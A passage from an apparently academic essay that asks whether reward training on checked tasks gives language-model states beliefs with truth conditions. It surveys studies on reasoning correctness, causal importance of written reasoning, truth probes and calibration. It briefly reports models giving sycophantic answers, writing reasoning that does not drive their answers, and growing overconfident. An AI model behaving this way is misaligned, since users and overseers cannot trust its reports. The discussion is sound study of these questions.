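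Critics of the reweighting view point out that pass@k gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Many of these studies use the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and a language model can do better by narrowing the range.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its reward-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but when they also checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because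 the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

The checker was a language model with 8 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes. They had it judge each piece of reasoning several times and checked some verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and their results were more favorable to base models. The base model had reached the answer by correct reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 hard but solvable school-level problems, and on five of six from AIME 2024. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in coding, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing, so lucky answers can't be the whole explanation.

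Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO strengthens correct reasoning on average, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while the others get it 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.44, so the average advantages are:

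correct reasoning: (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ 1.5

incorrect reasoning: (0.1 − 0.26) / 0.44 ≈ −0.4

The theorem explains how a verifier that doesn't check the reasoning can still improve it. But if no attempt used correct reasoning, there would be none to strengthen, so the theorem also describes reweighting, though a better kind that favours good arguments as well as right answers.

In *ProRL* (2025), whose title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and run for too few steps for the model to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged a loss on pass@k. Wen and colleagues mention another team that reported better pass@k at values of k up to 1,024. The crossing found by Yue and colleagues is therefore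 common but not inevitable.

More detailed rewards can also help. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. When another language model also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the success rate reached 92.2%, and some solutions combined steps in ways the researchers hadn't supplied. They conclude that a detailed reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. But at 3.9% per attempt, the base model's pass@100 would already have been about 98%. When they first trained a version never to give the right answer, partial credit taught it to reach more of the intermediate results, but its success rate stayed at zero.

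### Building new skills from old ones

A model might also learn something new by combining things it can already do. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, 50 can be made as (2 + 3) × (4 + 6), and 32 as 2 + (3 × (4 + 6)). The first solution is balanced, with two equal halves, while the second is nested, with each step inside the next. Reward training taught models to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, using structures absent from training. They learned balanced structures first and remained weak on nested ones. Pass@k doesn't show any of this because it measures only whether a model reached the target, not how.

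In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but models nearly always failed when a problem required two of them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reward training extended a model's skill to chains of three to five calculations if the model had first imitated worked examples of two-calculation chains, but training on the longer chains achieved nothing if it had seen only single calculations. This result qualifies an earlier finding that rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

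*Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on pairs of linked problems helped models solve chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 40.27% to 69.39%, and a 30-billion-parameter model from 58.49% to 78.38%. But models trained without linked problems could already solve many such chains, so the training again extended an existing skill.

Even a new combination needn't involve a new representation. On Papineau's approach, the caretaker's belief that 91 is the product of 7 and 13 gets its truth condition from concepts he already had. Similarly, if a model learns to chain two calculations, its states for the numbers may keep their content while training adds a way to pass the first result to the second calculation. The reward would then do more to explain why the model has a certain belief than what the belief is about.

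### Does the written reasoning cause the answer?

According to success semantics, a belief gets its truth condition through the actions it causes. Suppose a model writes that the first row of a table is now 5, 5, 8, and then gives the right final table. We can learn about the content of that written step, or of the state it produces, from the model's success only if the step helped to produce the answer. If the model would have answered the same way without the step, we learn as little about that content from its success as we learn about the woman's belief that it is Tuesday from her finding her umbrella.

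Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this link with two measures, causal importance and sufficiency. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning short at each token and made the model answer at once. The score is zero if the model's eventual answer is as probable before it reasons as afterwards. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and showed the rest to another language model. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer with or without seeing the question.

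Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The two measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

A model can score low for causal importance even when it used its reasoning. The measure averages over the whole text, so a model that finds the answer early and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it will score low. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended low, these models did about 5 percentage points better on average than the ones that reasoned. On tasks where either measure was high, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. So on many of the low-scoring tasks, the model probably didn't need the reasoning it wrote.

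This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that reward training makes reasoning more correct, since reasoning can be correct without affecting the answer. The reasoning's causal importance rose on some tasks, including Countdown, which makes it more likely that the combinations Park and colleagues studied produced the answers.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise causal importance and sufficiency. The first, used on eight tasks with very low scores, was to have the model imitate a stronger model's reasoning before reward training. With 512 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.75 instead of below 0.1. The second was to add either measure to the reward, which improved both and left accuracy roughly the same. A developer can therefore give written steps the causal role that a belief needs. But a step may still not be about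 what a reader would think it is about, because text can influence a model through features that readers ignore, such as its length. Sufficiency only partly rules this out, because it tests what another model can learn from the text.

When the written reasoning has no effect, something else inside the network must produce the answer, and that state could still be a belief.

### Internal states before and after training

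Few studies have looked for such states both before and after reward training. Clay and colleagues measured how varied the models' outputs were, and Mukherjee and colleagues compared weights, but neither measurement identifies a state or what it does. The closest study is *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which examines how training with spurious rewards changes a model layer by layer. It identifies certain layers where the model switches from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. If this is right, spurious rewards gave existing memories more control over the output. But the study assumes that when a model got a question wrong before training and right afterwards, the answer was in the pretraining data. Some of those answers could instead come from better reasoning, so the method partly assumes the reweighting it is supposed to show.

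No published study appears to have compared what a particular state with a plausible content does before and after training with verifiable rewards. Researchers could do this with the methods used on Othello-GPT, for example by finding a state that tracks whether a number is prime, altering it in both versions of the model, and comparing how the answers change.

| Base model | Reward-trained model | What training probably did |
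|---|---|---|
| No such state | Altering the state changes the answer | Created a representation |
| Altering the state has no effect on the answer | Altering it changes the answer | Gave an existing state a new job |
| Altering the state changes a few answers | Altering it changes most answers | Made the state do its old job more often |

The first result would be the hardest to establish, because the researchers might have failed to find the state in the base model. The second would fit Dretske's account of the rat, but only if the state came to control the answers because it tracked primes. To check that, the researchers could train a third copy with random rewards. If the state came to control the answers in that copy too, its tracking of primes wouldn't be needed to explain why.

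## Does content fixed on checked tasks carry over to unchecked claims?

Suppose training with verifiable rewards has given some of a model's states truth conditions, either by creating those states or by giving existing ones a new function. Nobody checks most of what the model later says. A verifier can catch the mistake if the model says that 90 is greater than 91, but it can't check the claim that Alexandria had more inhabitants than Rome in the year 100, because nobody can now count the people who lived in either city.

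### One state in two tasks

Success semantics gives a reason to expect content to carry over, because it assigns a truth condition to a belief rather than to each use of it. When the woman tells a friend that her umbrella is in the car, her belief has the same truth condition as when she goes to fetch the umbrella. The method of simultaneous equations depends on this, since it compares different actions that share a belief. So if the same internal state guides both a checked action and an unchecked assertion, the truth condition it gets from the action should also apply to the assertion.

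The argument assumes that the same state is at work in checked tasks and unchecked claims, and that it plays the same role in both. Suppose a model has a state, G, that it uses to compare quantities. A developer asks which is larger, 7 × 13 or 9 × 10. The model's states for 91 and 90 combine with G, it answers "7 × 13", and the verifier returns 1. Over many such tasks, answers that rely on G succeed when the first quantity is greater than the second, so G contributes "greater than" to a belief's truth condition. A user then asks whether Rome or Alexandria had more inhabitants in the year 100. If the model combines G with its states for the two populations and answers "Rome", its belief is true if and only if Rome had more inhabitants.

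But the model might answer "Rome" because it has memorized a sentence calling Rome the largest city of its time, in which case G would play no part in the answer. Or G might be active but compare something else, such as how often books describe each city as large. An experimenter could test for the first problem by reversing G inside the network. If this changes the answer about 91 and 90 but not the answer about Rome, the model isn't using G for both. She could test for the second by inventing two cities, giving the model their populations along with descriptions that suggest the opposite, and seeing whether the answer follows the populations or the descriptions.

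Even if the model passes both tests, G supplies only the comparison. We can't tell from success at arithmetic whether the states that G compares are about the populations of Rome and Alexandria or about historians' estimates of them. Those states must get their content from pretraining or from other checked tasks.

A sceptic could also give G an odd content, such as "greater than" where a verifier can check and "*called* greater by most writers" elsewhere. This content fits every reward, just as quus fits every small sum, and the reply again depends on how the network computes. If one mechanism produces the answers to both checked and unchecked questions, the clause about writers does nothing to explain the network's rewards, but this reply isn't available if the network uses two mechanisms.

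### Skill, accuracy and content

Researchers who say that reward training "transfers" may mean that a model's skill or accuracy carries over, which is different from its content carrying over. Suppose training has taught a model to multiply reliably, and a user asks it to estimate the population of ancient Alexandria. It multiplies the city's area by an assumed number of people per hectare. The multiplication is correct, but the assumed density is three times too high, so the estimate is too. Although the skill carried over without the accuracy, the model's belief may still be about Alexandria's population, and it must be for the estimate to count as a mistake about Alexandria.

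A model can also become more accurate without using the states that training shaped. It might learn to repeat better sources, and then give more true answers about ancient cities without comparing or multiplying anything. Content can also carry over without skill, as when a child knows what "more" means but miscounts.

Different parts of a skill transfer separately. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compared how two models trained with verifiable rewards on artificial tasks performed in mathematics. One did better on MATH-500, where it was more reliable at long mechanical calculations, and the other did better on five harder problem sets, where it chose better strategies. The study concludes that a preference for certain strategies transfers, but carrying them out still takes practice in the subject.

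### Four standards for a belief

To find out whether a model uses the same belief-like state across different subjects, researchers need a way to recognise that state. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The kind of representation they have in mind is an internal mark that separates the sentences a model takes to be true from those it takes to be false.

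| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The mark is mostly right where the model ought to know the truth | It marks "75 is bigger than 50" as true |
| Coherence | The mark treats logically related sentences consistently | It agrees on "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" |
| Uniformity | The same mark works in different subjects | It works for the sizes of numbers and for the locations of cities |
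| Use | The model relies on the mark when it decides what to write | Reversing the mark on "75 is bigger than 50" leads to bad advice |

In the last example, a user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If experimenters push the model's state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. This is close to success semantics, because the false belief makes the action fail.

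Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will". But on settled questions, truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online. In earlier work, they found that a published method for detecting a model's beliefs was more than 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences. A probe that does well on checked claims may therefore be detecting something that doesn't match truth on unchecked ones.

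A uniform mark would also not be enough to support the argument about G. A model could put the same mark on "91 is greater than 90" and "Rome had more inhabitants than Alexandria" even if "greater" and "more" contributed different things to the two sentences. The shared mark would suggest that the model believes both sentences, but not that the two beliefs share a part.

### How far truth signals generalise

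*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a sentence is negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the probes generalise less widely. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, a probe trained on single calculations such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on simple statements about which countries cities are in, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to judge correctness.

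The same probe did much worse on calculations with two or three operations. Even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Similarly, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the network did contain a signal that the two-city probe did not detect.

This is a problem for the carry-over argument, because most tasks with verifiable rewards take many steps. But Poulis and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and read their states only at the end of each statement. A model that writes out its working turns a long calculation into several short ones, and the signal might generalise better across those.

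Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of subjects on Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise (scores were about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds of data worked on all of them, so there was a general signal that training on one subject didn't find.

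The general signal did poorly on the standard of use, however. Ying and colleagues added signals to the activity of a smaller Llama model. Most signals specific to one subject slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, but the general signal slightly reduced it. They suggest that a probe may be able to read the general signal as a blend of specific ones, while only the specific ones affect what the model writes. If so, the most uniform signal doesn't guide the model's output as a belief would.

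Later training can also change how these signals are arranged. Probes trained on four of the subjects detected sycophantic lies with a score of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The study doesn't separate the effects of verifiable rewards from those of other training, so we can't tell from it whether training on checked answers would have the same effect.

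### What transfers from mathematics

There is more evidence about test scores. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO, with rewards for correct answers, and another learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions.

| Test | Base model | After rewards | After imitation |
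|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The rewarded copy improved on all five tests, though it had practised only mathematics. The other copy did about as well in mathematics and slightly better in planning, but got worse at the rest. Huan and colleagues also found that, on mathematics, the models' average internal activity moved less than half as far after reward training as after imitation. This fits the view that reward training leaves most states as they were, which would help them keep their content, but we can't tell from an average what happened to any one state.

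Some of these improvements may come from learning the right answer format, since a base model can lose marks for formatting. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) avoids this problem by testing on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems on which the base model already formatted its answers correctly. The base model scored 0.83, then 0.82 after imitation and 0.88 after subsequent reward training. The transfer is real but much smaller than one might expect from the planning scores above.

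Skill can also transfer in the other direction. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on logic puzzles and raised its ceiling on hard mathematics from 16% to 36%. Imitating puzzle solutions had already added 7 points before any rewards, so skill learned by imitation can transfer too.

Studies differ on which subjects benefit from training in others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in any of four subjects improved mathematics, whereas logic and puzzles mostly required training of their own. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training in mathematics helped other subjects the most, but training in those subjects did not improve mathematics. That study infers that mathematical training produces "broadly transferable representations". But its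 evidence is guaranteed minimum scores, and a model could score better by applying a better strategy to the same representations.

All these experiments use tests with an answer key. They show that success in one checked subject can lead to success in another, but they can't measure how accurate a model is on questions that have no answer key.

### Confidence that costs nothing

A model's confidence matters more when nobody can check its answer, because the user may have little else to judge it by. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that the usual reward of 1 or 0 is "indifferent to confidence". A model gets 0 whether it makes a confident mistake or admits it doesn't know.

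Under GRPO, a model's confidence in a wrong answer can even keep training from correcting it. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal, so training does not make that answer less likely. Training does make it less likely if the model gives the wrong answer six times and the right one twice. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that nothing in the objective reduces confident errors.

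Whether this makes models badly calibrated is a separate question. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Yu and colleagues say in their abstract that the usual reward degrades calibration, but their results support this only weakly. They measured confidence by how well a model's repeated answers agreed. After reward training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model and from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model, but fell from 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model.

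Broken down by question set, the averages show that all three models became better calibrated on HotpotQA, which they had trained on, but worse on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two of the other three sets. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.8% on HotpotQA but changed by less than two percentage points on each of the other three sets.

Other studies report larger effects. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training raised a Qwen model's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and it became too confident even in wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reward training made calibration substantially worse outside the subjects it covered. It proposes that the model state a confidence, q, between 0 and 1, and that the reward depend on it:

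reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives a confidence of 1, its average reward is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If it gives a confidence of 0.6, its average reward is 0.60 − (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.36, the highest it can get. Under the usual reward, it would average 0.60 whatever confidence it gave.

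A reward that depends on both correctness and stated confidence is harder to fit into success semantics. If success means full marks, only a correct answer with a confidence of 1 succeeds, and a model that honestly says 0.6 always fails. The theory would need to use average rewards instead, as Lewis did when he assigned degrees of belief and desire together.

The evidence on factual errors is also mixed. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, argue that rewarding only the outcome encourages overconfidence and unsound reasoning, and so increases hallucination, the confident invention of facts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. But the rewarded model in Huan and colleagues' experiment got better at recognising made-up content. These results may be compatible, because recognising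 an invention is a different task from not producing one. They all concern accuracy, and a claim can be inaccurate only if it has content. A model that invents a battle, for example, has said something false about the past.

### Rewards for subjects without exact checks

Developers have tried to extend rewards to more subjects. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used college-level exam questions, each with an expert's answer, in 48 subjects, including history, philosophy and religious studies. A second language model compared the last line of the trained model's response with the expert's answer, and the reward was the probability the second model gave to "correct". With this reward, the trained model scored 31.2% on test questions, up from 24.2% with a simple matching rule. In the humanities, its score rose from 27.7% to 35.6%.

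An answer counts as successful here if the judging model finds that it matches the expert's. The judge learned from a larger model that agreed closely with human raters, in tests, about which answers matched, so the judge may not add many mistakes of its own. But the raters were also comparing answers with the expert's, not with the facts. Su and colleagues praise the exam answers for following the curriculum, but on a disputed question in history or philosophy, a curriculum records what its designers decided to teach.

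In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the judge. The model writes its reasoning, the training program inserts the stored answer after it, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to that answer. If the stored answer is "1453" and the reasoning leads the model to give "1453" a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.7. When only one answer is acceptable, the average reward is the same as it would be from checking for an exact match. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 47.2% to 54.6% in history, from 48.7% to 54.9% in philosophy and from 31.4% to 37.3% in law.

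The method uses the stored answer as its standard instead of a verifier. If that answer is false, reasoning that makes it seem likely gets a higher reward than reasoning that makes the truth seem likely. Both methods therefore extend rewards to new subjects, but they still rely on what somebody believed, unlike a test that runs a program.

### Claims on which no success may depend

Content might also carry over through a model's goals. Checked tasks in many subjects could give a model the goal of saying what is true. If that goal also guides its unchecked assertions, saying "Rome had more inhabitants" succeeds if and only if the sentence is true. Since the sentence already has a meaning in English, the belief behind it would get its truth condition from the sentence. But the rewards may fit the goal of saying what an examiner would accept just as well, so a developer needs cases in which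 the truth and the examiner's opinion differ. Such cases are easier to find in some subjects than in others.

For the distant past, she can use more recent cases. She could ask the model which of two towns had more inhabitants in 2020, give it an old estimate along with evidence that the estimate is wrong, and check its answer against a census. A model that followed the estimate would lose the reward. If the states that handle "had more inhabitants in 2020" also handle "had more inhabitants in the year 100", there is good reason to think the claim about Rome is about inhabitants, even though no action now depends on how many there were. The claim could still be false, since this training would not improve the model's evidence about Rome. The truth of some claims about the distant past also has practical consequences, since someone who digs for a Roman wall under a field finds it only if it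 is there.

Moral claims are harder. In "Breaking that promise was wrong", the words "breaking" and "promise" also occur in claims that a program could check, such as "She kept her promise", but "wrong" in its moral sense does not. Saying that someone who wants to do the right thing succeeds only if her moral belief is true doesn't explain the content of "wrong", because it describes her desire in moral terms and so assumes that content. Some philosophers hold that moral claims express attitudes and don't describe facts. If they are right, there may be no truth condition to carry over.

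Ying and colleagues found with probes that a signal for factual truth also worked for ethical examples, but this may not show that content carries over to unchecked claims. The ethical examples, such as "I told the jury the correct information", were labelled for whether people generally regard the behaviour as ethical. A description of a good act is no more likely to be true than a description of a bad one, so the signal may track something like general approval, which true statements and good acts both tend to receive.

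Some claims that a model makes about itself are easier to check than others. "I can solve this problem" can be checked by letting the model try. "I am 60% sure" can be checked over many answers, as the reward based on stated confidence does. Even then, the state behind the claim may not be the one that governs the model's answers. In their calibration study, Yu and colleagues found that a model trained with this reward stated different confidences when it gave the same answer in different words. They conclude that such training calibrates the report and not the underlying uncertainty. "I added the units first" can be checked in principle, if researchers can trace the calculation inside the network, but an ordinary verifier checks only the sum.

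"I enjoyed working on this" has no comparable check. The word "enjoyed" gets its meaning from people, and the model learned to use it from what they wrote. If users rated the sentence highly, training would make the model say it more often, but the sentence's success would depend on whether it pleased users, not on whether the model had enjoyed anything.
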